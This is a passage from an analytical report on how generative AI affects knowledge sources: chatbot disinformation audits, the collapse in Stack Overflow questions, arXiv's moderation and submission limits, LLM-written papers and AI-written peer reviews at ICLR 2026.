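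The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would be only 13%. The audits also covered different chatbots and may have scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In an earlier audit of a different Russian network, NewsGuard included answers that repeated a claim with a disclaimer. Excluding them would have lowered its rate from 32% to 27%.

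Neither audit estimates how often ordinary users encounter these claims, and both tested models that companies have since replaced. A newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that chatbots did "surprisingly well". After NPR told Microsoft which searches had failed, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, but the underlying gaps remained.

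Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation, but manipulation can also create data voids. When somebody invents a story, no reputable source has covered it yet. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day can create many such voids before fact-checkers notice them.

### What checking offers a machine reader

A Grokipedia reader can notice a strange source and look elsewhere, but someone reading a chatbot's answer may see only a sentence and a link, so they depend heavily on which pages the system retrieved.

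A system that finds the same statement in Wikipedia and Grokipedia might treat the agreement as confirmation. If Grok adapted the article from Wikipedia, there is only one source, and the system would accept the power station's faulty date line. Wikipedia's editors discourage citations of Grokipedia, partly to avoid circular sourcing.

Checking also leaves gaps in an encyclopedia, which are useful because they show where sources are lacking. Wikipedia's editors remove articles when they can't find adequate sources, and a retrieval system that then finds nothing can report that. A model can fill the same gap with a fluent article and dozens of references. Millions of Grokipedia's articles have no recorded visits, and on some of their subjects a retrieval system may find little besides the Grokipedia article.

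Wikipedia's checks are also weakest on obscure subjects, but the site's public history shows when someone added a sentence, which source they gave and whether anyone challenged it. A retrieval system could use that record to ignore very recent changes or passages with warning notices.

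## Stack Overflow and the loss of public questions

Wikipedia's human readership is shrinking by around a tenth a year, but on Stack Overflow new questions have almost stopped. Programmers posted about 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. ChatGPT probably caused most of the decline, though it had begun before ChatGPT's release.

### Why the published counts differ

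Most published counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the databases of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, got these yearly totals from it in August 2026. The last column is calculated from these totals.

| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −4% |
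| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

Stack Overflow gained only 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) is the source of the September figure and also reports 808 questions for October up to the 24th. At that rate, the October total would be a little above 1,000.

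A month's question count shrinks over time because the tool leaves out questions that moderators and askers have deleted. For July 2026, PPC Land found 1,442 questions in early August, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) gave 1,304 a week later, and Cornelißen found 1,175 in October. The newest complete month therefore looks too high compared with earlier ones, which may be why PPC Land saw a 34% rise from June to July.

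Deletion can't explain every difference, because Cornelißen's later count is higher than PPC Land's for both June 2026 (1,705 against 1,076) and December 2025 (4,166 against 3,314). Perhaps the queries differed, or someone restored deleted questions. Small monthly changes in 2026 therefore mean little, but the overall fall of about 99% isn't in doubt.

PPC Land argues that the true fall is even steeper than the visible questions show, because old questions have had more time to be deleted. Figures in The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company* suggest it is slightly less steep. Including deleted questions, the monthly total peaked at around 300,000 at the start of the pandemic and was just under 7,000 in December 2025. Of the questions from April 2020, 182,854 are still visible, so roughly two-fifths of the questions from that time have been deleted, compared with about half of those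 from December 2025.

Including deleted questions also moves the peak in questions asked from 2014 to 2020. People were trying to ask more questions for six years after the visible total began to fall.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a fall after that date is weak evidence by itself that ChatGPT was the cause. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four forums whose users had less reason, or less opportunity, to switch to ChatGPT. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault, programming forums in countries where OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly.

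Weekly posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. At the earlier rate of decline, that drop would have taken nearly three years. The researchers used difference-in-differences on data from January 2022 to May 2023, taking the logarithm of weekly posts so that they could compare forums of very different sizes. The estimated effect was −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow averaged 15% fewer posts over the whole period than it would have had if it had followed the other forums. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023.

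Questions alone fell by 10% on average, with a standard error large enough that chance could account for the drop. Answers must therefore have fallen more than questions did.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a minimum, because some people on the comparison forums were using ChatGPT too. The result also holds without the Russian and Chinese forums, where nobody knows how many users bypassed the restrictions on ChatGPT.

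The loss would matter less if ChatGPT had taken over only the dull questions. The researchers scored each post by its upvotes and downvotes after five weeks and found no significant change in quality. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, while the share with positive scores briefly rose slightly. Votes don't measure difficulty, however, so the remaining questions may have been harder.

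The paper describes similar declines among more and less experienced users, but this is true only of people who had posted before. Relative to the comparison forums, posts fell by 22% among users with 1 to 100 earlier posts, 15% among those with more than 100, and about 8% among first-time users. Users with more than ten earlier posts cut back mainly on answering, perhaps because fewer people would see their answers.

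Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a different conclusion about newcomers. They compared the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier and found that the average age of askers' accounts rose, which suggests that newer members were leaving first. Both findings could be right because the measures differ. Someone can open an account years before posting, and if newcomers became scarcer on every forum, a comparison between forums would hide most of the change. Burtch and colleagues also estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%.

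Posting on Stack Overflow seems to have fallen most on subjects where ChatGPT had the most material to learn from, which is good evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for languages with more public code on GitHub, where programmers share their projects. The correlation was −0.45 across 69 languages and related tools. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell especially fast, while those about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, may have risen. Burtch and colleagues found large falls for self-contained coding topics and small ones for subjects such as Amazon Web Services, where the answer often depends on the asker's own system.

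The comparison with other forums does not work much beyond mid-2023, because capable models became available in Russia and China and models improved at mathematics. The later fall in questions coincided with rapid adoption of AI. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools in the company's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

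Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has said that the decline since early 2023 was mostly in simple questions and that people still bring complex ones to the site. Programmers asked 109,120 questions in November 2022. If they were still bringing all their complex questions to the site in September 2026, fewer than one in a hundred of the 2022 questions could have been complex. That is very hard to believe, and it fits badly with the voting results.

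### Strict moderators, rival forums and a full archive

Many programmers blame the site itself. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* says that around 2020 developers began joining groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. As the archive grew to its current size of about 24 million questions, programmers with common problems could also often find an existing answer, and moderators closed repeats as duplicates.

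The deleted questions support part of this account. Until 2020, the number of visible questions slipped because the site kept a smaller share of what people asked, not because fewer people were asking. That fits the complaints about strictness, though it would also fit a drop in the quality of the questions. It is less consistent with the idea that the archive had already answered everything.

None of these causes explains the sudden drop in questions that began in the winter of 2022. The archive had been filling gradually, and moderators had already been strict for years. If the number of questions had kept falling by 15% a year after 2022, users would have asked about 820,000 in 2025, seven or eight times the actual number.

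| Feature of the data | Older causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible questions slip after 2014 while attempts to ask rise | Strict moderation fits | Too early for ChatGPT |
| Falls of 15% a year from 2020 to 2022 | Rival forums fit, as does the end of the pandemic surge | Nearly all before ChatGPT |
| A sharp break soon after November 2022 | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Larger falls for the most popular languages | A full archive might contribute, but not so suddenly | Good fit |
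| Steeper falls in 2024 and 2025 | Poor fit | Good fit, as more developers used AI |

The older causes may still have sped up the later fall. Programmers who expect their questions to be closed have more reason to try a chatbot first. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI, partly because moderators went on strike in 2023. But the strike lasted only two months, and the steepest falls came after it.

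### Why Reddit held up better

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit communities for developers, which covered many of the same topics, and found no sign of a decline up to March 2023. They also found no gain, which Reddit might have seen if people had simply moved from a strict site to a friendlier one. They suggest that social ties protected Reddit, because developers there know one another better and come for more than an answer. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure those ties.

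Google's AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's search visits but may have helped Reddit. Google keeps sexually explicit material out of the overviews, but communities that Reddit marks "not safe for work" still appear in ordinary search results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) therefore used those communities as a comparison group. It followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared them before and after 15 August 2024, when Google extended the overviews to six more countries. After that date, ordinary communities had 12.0% more comments a day and 12.4% more people commenting than if they had followed the comparison group's trend.

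The estimate depends on the two kinds of community otherwise having followed the same trend. If adult communities lost comments for an unrelated reason, the others would appear to have gained. Reddit may also be a special case. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that AI Overviews have cited it very often since it agreed to share data with Google.

There are other reasons not to expect the same benefit for Stack Overflow. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on new posts, and Stack Overflow's problem is a lack of new questions. The gain in comments was also more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in factual ones, and they classify a forum for people learning Python as factual. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions inside the search page, the experience-based communities' advantage turned slightly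 negative for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters.

A model can describe what it is like to maintain a certain database for five years, but it hasn't done it. Someone choosing a database may want to hear from several people who have, and to see them disagree. Even on narrow technical questions, a public thread has an advantage over a chat because it is dated and anyone who finds the answer wrong can add a note for the next reader. Cornelißen gives the example of a comment warning that a solution stops working from version 3.

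Current models can often find an answer that nobody has written down by running the code, reading the error and trying again. Techzine quotes a practitioner who says that models answer common questions well but can only speculate about problems nobody has solved before, which is less true than it used to be.

### The ban on ChatGPT answers and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the model's release. Liu (2026) reports in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* that the site's moderators said the answers read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. This was flooding in the strict sense, and it came shortly before the site lost most of its questions. Published post counts leave out the answers moderators deleted, so they can't be used to measure the size of the flood.

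Readers weren't reliable checkers. Liu cites an experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's answers with the human answers that askers had accepted. ChatGPT's were longer and often wrong, but people preferred them about a third of the time, usually for their style.

Many of Stack Overflow's sister sites soon announced similar rules. Liu searched 3.8 million answers on 170 of these sites, excluding Stack Overflow, for 56 words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". From the spring of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. To check whether a general drift in vocabulary could explain this, Liu drew 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and the largest increase for any list was only 7%.

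The rise was uneven. On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, the words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words, while on the most edited third their frequency didn't change. The sites without a rise were mainly those where authors revised their own answers, and other people's edits made little additional difference. Perhaps these authors are less inclined to paste in a chatbot's answer, but Liu can't test this because nobody knows who used a model. Liu also can't tell whether the bans worked, because there is no record of which sites adopted one.

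A ban on machine-written answers helps moderators only if it is easy to enforce. Testing whether a programming answer works can take longer than writing it did, so the ban saves time by letting moderators remove a machine-written answer without testing it. But they first have to be confident that a machine wrote it. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on AI-text detectors. Moderators were on strike over the policy on AI content from June until 2 August.

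Detectors wrongly accuse some people, and many false accusations would harm a site that depends on volunteers. But without detectors, moderators need other evidence, such as a sudden change in how someone writes, or have to go back to checking the code. Wikipedia's editors later dealt with the same problem by requiring evidence beyond a detector score, then letting people remove a proven offender's other contributions without reading them.

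### More revenue from fewer questions

Prosus, a Dutch technology group, bought Stack Overflow in 2021 for about $1.8 billion. The Citizen gathered Stack Overflow's results from Prosus's reports, and the table shows them with the number of questions in the preceding calendar year.

| Year to March | Revenue | Trading loss | New questions in the preceding calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $94 million | $84 million | 1,336,266 |
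| 2024 | $98 million | $57 million | 788,512 |
| 2025 | $115 million | $22 million | 398,648 |

The following year Prosus reported Stack Overflow's results only in combination with those of GoodHabitz, an online training company. Their combined revenue rose 11% to $189 million, mainly because of Stack Overflow, and both companies made a profit, according to Prosus' *Summary from the annual report* (2026).

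The company can earn more from fewer questions because much of its revenue doesn't depend on the public site. By March 2023 its largest known business product, a private version of the site for companies, was bringing in $55 million a year, more than half of its revenue at the time. The company also sells advertising and licenses its archive to AI developers. Prosus doesn't publish the licensing revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from it. PPC Land reports that Reddit made $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

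Stack Overflow is in a weaker position than Reddit to charge for its text. Its contributors publish under licences that let anyone reuse their posts with credit, so it has to sell something beyond the text itself, as Wikimedia Enterprise does. An archive of programming answers also loses value as software changes, unless people keep adding to it.

By March 2024, Prosus had written off $1.178 billion of the value of Stack Overflow, or 68% of the purchase price. It attributed these write-downs to interest rates and the wider economy. In the year to March 2026, it wrote off another $482 million, mainly on Stack Overflow and GoodHabitz, and blamed disruption by generative AI.

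In October 2026 Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community rejected predictions that the company is dying, arguing that they confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). This is a fair description of the existing archive, which people and models can still use. But it doesn't apply to the problems programmers solve from now on, and the company's private product keeps those solutions inside the firms that pay for it.

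### Problems solved in private

Suppose 500 programmers run into the same bug, and each would need three hours to fix it alone. If the first one posts the solution and the others find it in five minutes, they spend about 45 hours in total. If nobody posts it, they spend 1,500. But if a language model can fix the bug for each of them in five minutes, a public answer adds almost nothing. The harm from losing public answers therefore depends on how often a person solves a problem that a language model couldn't and doesn't post the solution, like the engineer with the rare bug in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

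This is most likely to happen with new software, because models have had little text about it to learn from. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) offers limited evidence for this. It measured how badly a language model predicted the text of questions posted between July 2024 and July 2025. Its examples of Stack Overflow questions that were both very hard to predict and very widely read concern tools that were then new, such as LangGraph, which programmers use to build AI agents, and MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software. The popular questions that the model predicted easily were about long-familiar problems.

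These are only a few examples, and an unfamiliar product name can make a question hard to predict even if the model could answer it. A direct test would compare how often a model's code worked across pairs of programming libraries released after its training. The libraries in each pair would be equally well documented but have very different amounts of public discussion. The test should let the model look things up, as programmers' tools now do. According to PPC Land, Google has opened a service that gives AI systems about 40 million pages of documentation and refreshes its index daily. But documentation describes how software should behave, while forum threads were often about the cases where it didn't.

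The question counts are ambiguous evidence. In early 2023 people kept asking on Stack Overflow about the languages ChatGPT knew least about, but by 2026 they had nearly stopped asking there about anything. Models may have become good enough at new software that few people need help, or programmers may have stopped posting because so few people are left to answer. Some have also moved to the discussion pages of open-source projects on GitHub, where their questions are still public but aren't counted in Stack Overflow's totals.

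Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that AI companies own the data from their users' chats and can use it to improve their models. When a programmer corrects a chatbot in a private conversation and then reports that the fix worked, the company running the chatbot has a record much like an accepted answer on Stack Overflow, but one that its competitors and the public can't see.

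## arXiv's moderators and the limit on submissions

Stack Overflow now has almost no new questions to check, but arXiv received twice as many papers in September 2026 as in September 2024. arXiv is the largest archive of preprints, which are research papers that authors make public before or without peer review. It opened in 1991 and is free for authors and readers. It had 2,980,812 papers on 12 March 2026, according to its own running count, *Monthly Submissions*.

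### What a moderator checks

arXiv's moderators don't referee papers. They decide which subject category a submission belongs in and whether it is research that scholars in the field might want to read. They can decline a paper because it is unoriginal, insignificant, plagiarised or carelessly prepared, but they don't give authors feedback. There are about 300 of them, all volunteers with the highest degree in their field. One of them, the late astrophysicist Ralph Wijers, spent about 30 seconds on a paper and at most half an hour a day on the work, according to Physics Today.

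In half a minute, a moderator can see that a paper is in the wrong category, but can't discover that an experiment never took place. The Chinese journalist 闻乐 (2026) describes a demonstration by Raphael Wimmer, who studies how people interact with computers. With an AI writing tool, Wimmer took 54 seconds to produce a paper about an experiment that nobody had done.

At Wijers's pace, a first look at all of September's 40,363 submissions would take about 336 hours, or little more than an hour for each moderator, so most of the work must be something other than first looks. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. If each ticket took 15 minutes, which is a guess, the tickets would take nearly seven times as long as the first looks.

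### How submissions doubled

arXiv had been growing for decades before ChatGPT, and for almost two years after its release the growth hardly changed. The table combines arXiv's own figures with a count for November 2022 from Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. The growth rates are calculated from these counts.

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the row above |
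|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 9% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Greater interest in AI as a subject can't explain all of the increase, because submissions to the other categories also roughly doubled. Early chatbots could polish a paper, but somebody still had to do the research. Later systems could also write the code, run the analysis and draft the whole text, which may explain the timing of the increase.

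Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, he said, good papers can wait for days or weeks. Scientific American had earlier reported that arXiv usually posted papers the next day, but that papers flagged by a moderator could wait for weeks. Papers with nothing wrong with them now seem to face delays too.

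Nobody outside arXiv can say whether moderators also reject a larger share of papers, because arXiv doesn't release data on the submissions it turns away.

### The rule on survey papers

arXiv's first major restriction came on 31 October 2025 and applied only to computer science. Authors of survey articles and position papers (which argue for a point of view) now have to show that the paper has already passed peer review. Without proof of acceptance, arXiv will probably reject it, The Decoder reports. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. A moderator can check a proof of acceptance quickly, but only because a journal or conference has already done the slow part.

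arXiv published no figures to support its claim that LLMs were behind the surveys, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, looked for some. They used one language model to sort papers into surveys or position papers and everything else, then ran a sample of the titles and abstracts through Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses. It flagged 43.3% of the surveys and position papers from 2025 and 23.3% of the others. It flagged none of the papers they tested from before ChatGPT. A second method, which estimates the share of LLM text in a large group of papers from the adjectives they contain, gave 28.2% and 18.9%.

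So arXiv was right that surveys were more likely to be LLM-written. But computer scientists post far more papers of other kinds, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 26,801 of those were LLM-written in 2025, almost six times the 4,783 among surveys and position papers. (Applying Pangram's percentages to their yearly totals gives somewhat higher numbers but a similar ratio.) The "LLM-written" label is loose, because the estimates rely on abstracts. When the researchers checked the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, Pangram flagged only 51% of the surveys and 59% of the others.

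Elazar and Antoniak overstate their case when they conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way of saving moderators' time. By their figures, the rule covers about 8% of computer science papers and 15% of the LLM-written ones, so it covers more LLM-written papers than a random cut of the same size would. They could also study only papers that arXiv had posted, so they couldn't count the surveys that moderators had read and rejected.

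Their point that the rule affects some fields much more than others is more persuasive. About 49% of the papers in Computers and Society are surveys or position papers, compared with 2% in Computer Vision. The rule therefore barely affects Computer Vision but could restrict about half the output of Computers and Society, where arguing a position is a normal way to do research.

### Endorsements, bans and closed subjects

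In November 2025 arXiv announced that every submission would need an English version. Wijers told Physics Today that moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read, a problem small Wikipedias also have. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough.

According to AlternativeTo, arXiv added a penalty in May that can bar authors from submitting for a year if their paper contains clear signs that nobody checked a model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's comments to its user. Every author is responsible for the whole paper, regardless of who used the model. Like English Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule, the penalty will miss a paper that cites real work for claims the work doesn't contain.

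arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the main aim was to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly, in a comment reproduced by the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Before the change, a rejected author lost nothing by submitting again. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce the ban on a large scale. A ban can deter people without catching most of them, however, if losing a year's access matters enough.

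Other archives took more drastic steps. The Center for Open Science stopped accepting papers on its general preprint server in August 2025. SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give the archive time to write a policy, and encourage people to submit such papers elsewhere.

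### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators had previously restricted only people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write, but AI has made it hard to say how much that is.

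The details matter because they determine who can avoid the limit:

- It covers all subject categories together, and an earlier limit of three active submissions at any one time still applies.
- It counts against the person who submits the paper but not against the co-authors.
- A rejected paper uses up one of the two submissions, because a moderator has spent time on it.
- A paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count.
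- There is no exemption for conference deadlines or for people with a backlog of papers.
- Revised versions of posted papers have their own limit, which is one a week after the fifth version.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in the first month of the limit. If they had grown from September's level at the average rate of the previous two years, about 3% a month, they would have reached roughly 41,500, so the limit had no visible effect on the total.

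The limit applies to submitters, so a team of five can still send in ten papers a month by taking turns. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, points out that it would work equally well for a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of mass-produced papers.

It is also possible that few people were submitting more than two papers a month before the limit. If 1,000 people had each been submitting ten, holding them to two would have removed 8,000 papers a month, a fifth of the total, and no such drop occurred. Either there were far fewer of these people or they quickly found co-authors to submit for them. If most of the growth comes from ordinary researchers who used to write three papers a year and now write five, a limit of 24 a year won't slow it.

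The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the limit helps moderators. If moderators spend half a minute looking at each of 40,000 papers and another 20 minutes on each of 1,000 bad ones, the bad papers take up half their time. Stopping those papers would halve the work but lower the total by only 2–3%. The number of support tickets and the wait for a typical paper would be better evidence, particularly over several months, since authors need time to adjust.

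### Polished writing as a sign of good work

If moderators have only half a minute, they have to rely partly on how a paper reads. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether that still works. They collected preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology archive bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

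To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. An abstract from after ChatGPT's release counted as LLM-assisted if its word frequencies were close enough to those of the rewritten abstracts. They treated authors as LLM users from their first LLM-assisted abstract onwards and compared them with similar authors who had no such abstracts. They left out papers in the core AI fields, which were growing anyway.

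| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in an author's output after adopting an LLM | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

These figures probably overstate how much LLMs increased output. Someone who submits five papers in one spring has five chances to set off the detector, so the method will tend to date adoption to the start of a busy period. People who are about to write more may also be more likely to look for a tool. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't established cause and effect. The findings are still compatible with arXiv's slow overall growth up to 2024. If a fifth of authors had adopted LLMs and each wrote 36% more, the total would have risen by only about 7%.

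To examine the link with quality, the researchers measured the complexity of each abstract with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They also checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. In all three archives, papers without signs of LLM use were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex. More complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication among LLM-assisted papers, even though these papers were more complex on average. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

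This is good evidence that complex writing has stopped being a reliable sign of merit, as Spence's argument about signals implies it would once it became easier to produce. It doesn't show that LLMs make research worse. The detector misses authors who heavily edit a model's output, so the LLM-assisted group overrepresents those who pasted it in unread. Reviewers may also mark down sound work because they dislike the style. And most people don't consider long words in long sentences good prose, although the researchers found the same reversal for promotional language.

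A dense, confident abstract may now indicate either strong or weak work, depending on who or what wrote it, which is worse for a moderator than having no signal. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can't judge work by its writing may rely instead on the author's reputation and university.

### Authors who gain from LLMs

That would hurt the people who benefit most from LLMs. Researchers who learned English as a second language have always had to put more effort into writing up the same science. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% among LLM users with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 23.7% among those with European names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the gap is in the expected direction and wider in the other two archives. Some of the extra papers must therefore report research that was always worth publishing.

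LLM users also seem to read more widely. After adopting LLMs, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous. This counts against the fear that LLMs lead everyone to the same well-known papers.

Avasthi's main objection to the limit is that it ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, and so reaches the limit first. Avasthi also mentions a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. The laboratory can easily avoid the limit by having three members submit one paper each. The student has no co-authors and has to wait, though only for a few weeks unless there are many chapters. This loophole weakens the limit but makes it tolerable for most honest teams,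 so the burden falls on productive people who work alone.

Cutts defends slowing down by arguing that publishing more papers isn't the same as making more progress. This argument has some merit, since a researcher limited to two papers has a reason to combine four thin ones. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after studying about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. But Avasthi argues that preprint servers are well suited to small results, including failed experiments, because journals rarely accept them. Merging these results into longer papers could delay them for months.

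### Rationing, fees, deposits and reputation

Rationing is simple and costs authors no money, but it treats a careful author's third paper like a paper mill's. Charging for submissions would let people who value a third submission buy one. In an invented example, acceptance is worth $50 to an author and writing costs nothing.

| Rule | Who submits | Average cost per paper to an author with a 95% chance of acceptance |
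|---|---|---|
| $20 fee | Anyone with a better than 40% chance | $20 |
| $33 deposit, returned on acceptance | Anyone with a better than 40% chance | $1.65 |
| Two submissions a month | Anyone, up to twice | Nothing, but a third paper has to wait |

The deposit discourages the same people as the fee while costing good authors very little. But it works only if authors know their chances, which they tend to overestimate. Losing a few deposits might correct that, at least among the frequent submitters whom arXiv most wants to discourage.

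Money has other drawbacks. A student in a poor country could be kept out by a sum that means nothing to a paper mill's customer, whose promotion may depend on the paper. Authors would also dispute more rejections if each one cost them $33, and disputes take up staff time. arXiv could get some of the same effect without money by giving back the monthly slot when it accepts a paper. A productive author with a good record would then never reach the limit, while someone whose papers kept failing would be stopped after two. arXiv would have less control over its moderators' total workload, since accepted papers also take their time, but only half a minute each.

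Endorsements and bans rely on reputation, which good authors already have and don't want to lose. They also make the monthly limit harder to evade, because a paper mill that rotates submitters needs an endorsement for each new one. But they disadvantage people outside established research groups, who may have good work and nobody to vouch for it.

Avasthi proposes judging the paper instead of the person. Authors would attach their data, code and records of how they used AI, software would check whether the results follow from them, and well-documented papers would go through faster. Honest researchers already have most of this material, and faking it takes work, so asking for it could separate them from dishonest ones, as the effort of writing a paper once did. But a theoretical paper may have no data to attach, and models are also getting better at producing convincing data and code.

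## AI-written peer reviews at ICLR 2026

arXiv leaves the slow part of checking research to journals and conferences, whose reviewers usually work unpaid. These reviewers can now have a language model write their reports, so checking has become as easy to fake as writing. The best evidence of how often they do this comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public.

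Each ICLR submission goes to about four reviewers, who summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, ask questions and score it. The authors reply, the reviewers may change their scores, and a more senior researcher called an area chair considers all of this and recommends a decision. For the 2026 conference, ICLR reports 19,525 valid submissions, two-thirds more than the year before. It received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers and accepted 5,355 papers.

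### What peer review costs

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how much time researchers spend reviewing for journals. They started from the 4.7 million articles published in 2020 and assumed that journals had rejected another 3.8 million after review. They counted three reviews for each published article and two for each rejected one, which gives 21.8 million reviews. At six hours each, that is about 131 million hours, or the full-time work of roughly 74,000 people. They valued the share done by reviewers in the United States at $1.5 billion, using an average academic wage of $69.25 an hour.

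The six-hour estimate comes from reviewers' own recollections, and surveys have given figures from five to eight and a half hours. If ICLR's reviews also took six hours each, reviewers spent about 457,000 hours on the 2026 conference. That time would be worth $32 million at the American wage or $15 million at the Chinese one. A typical reviewer handled four papers and would have spent about 25 hours on them.

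This estimate leaves out a great deal of checking by journal editors. Aczel and colleagues assume that editors reject 45 of every 100 submissions without sending them for review, which implies about seven million such rejections in 2020. Finding reviewers for the rest also takes longer. Achim reports that fewer people accept invitations to review, which means editors must invite about nine people to get two reviewers, up from five in 2018. Editors may also learn less from a quick first look than they used to. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says of AI-assisted articles that "they sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there".

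Conferences have to find all their reviewers at once. AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, twice as many as the previous year. It needed over 28,000 reviewers and senior committee members, nearly three times as many as before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot can save most of the 25 hours, and the area chair may not notice. The economist Alex Imas has pointed out that judging the quality of an AI-written review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper.

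### One review in five

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published in November 2025, reports the results of running Pangram's detectors on ICLR 2026 papers and reviews. The data covered 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. Authors had been complaining about AI-written reviews, including one that asked 40 questions, and a researcher had offered a bounty for an analysis.

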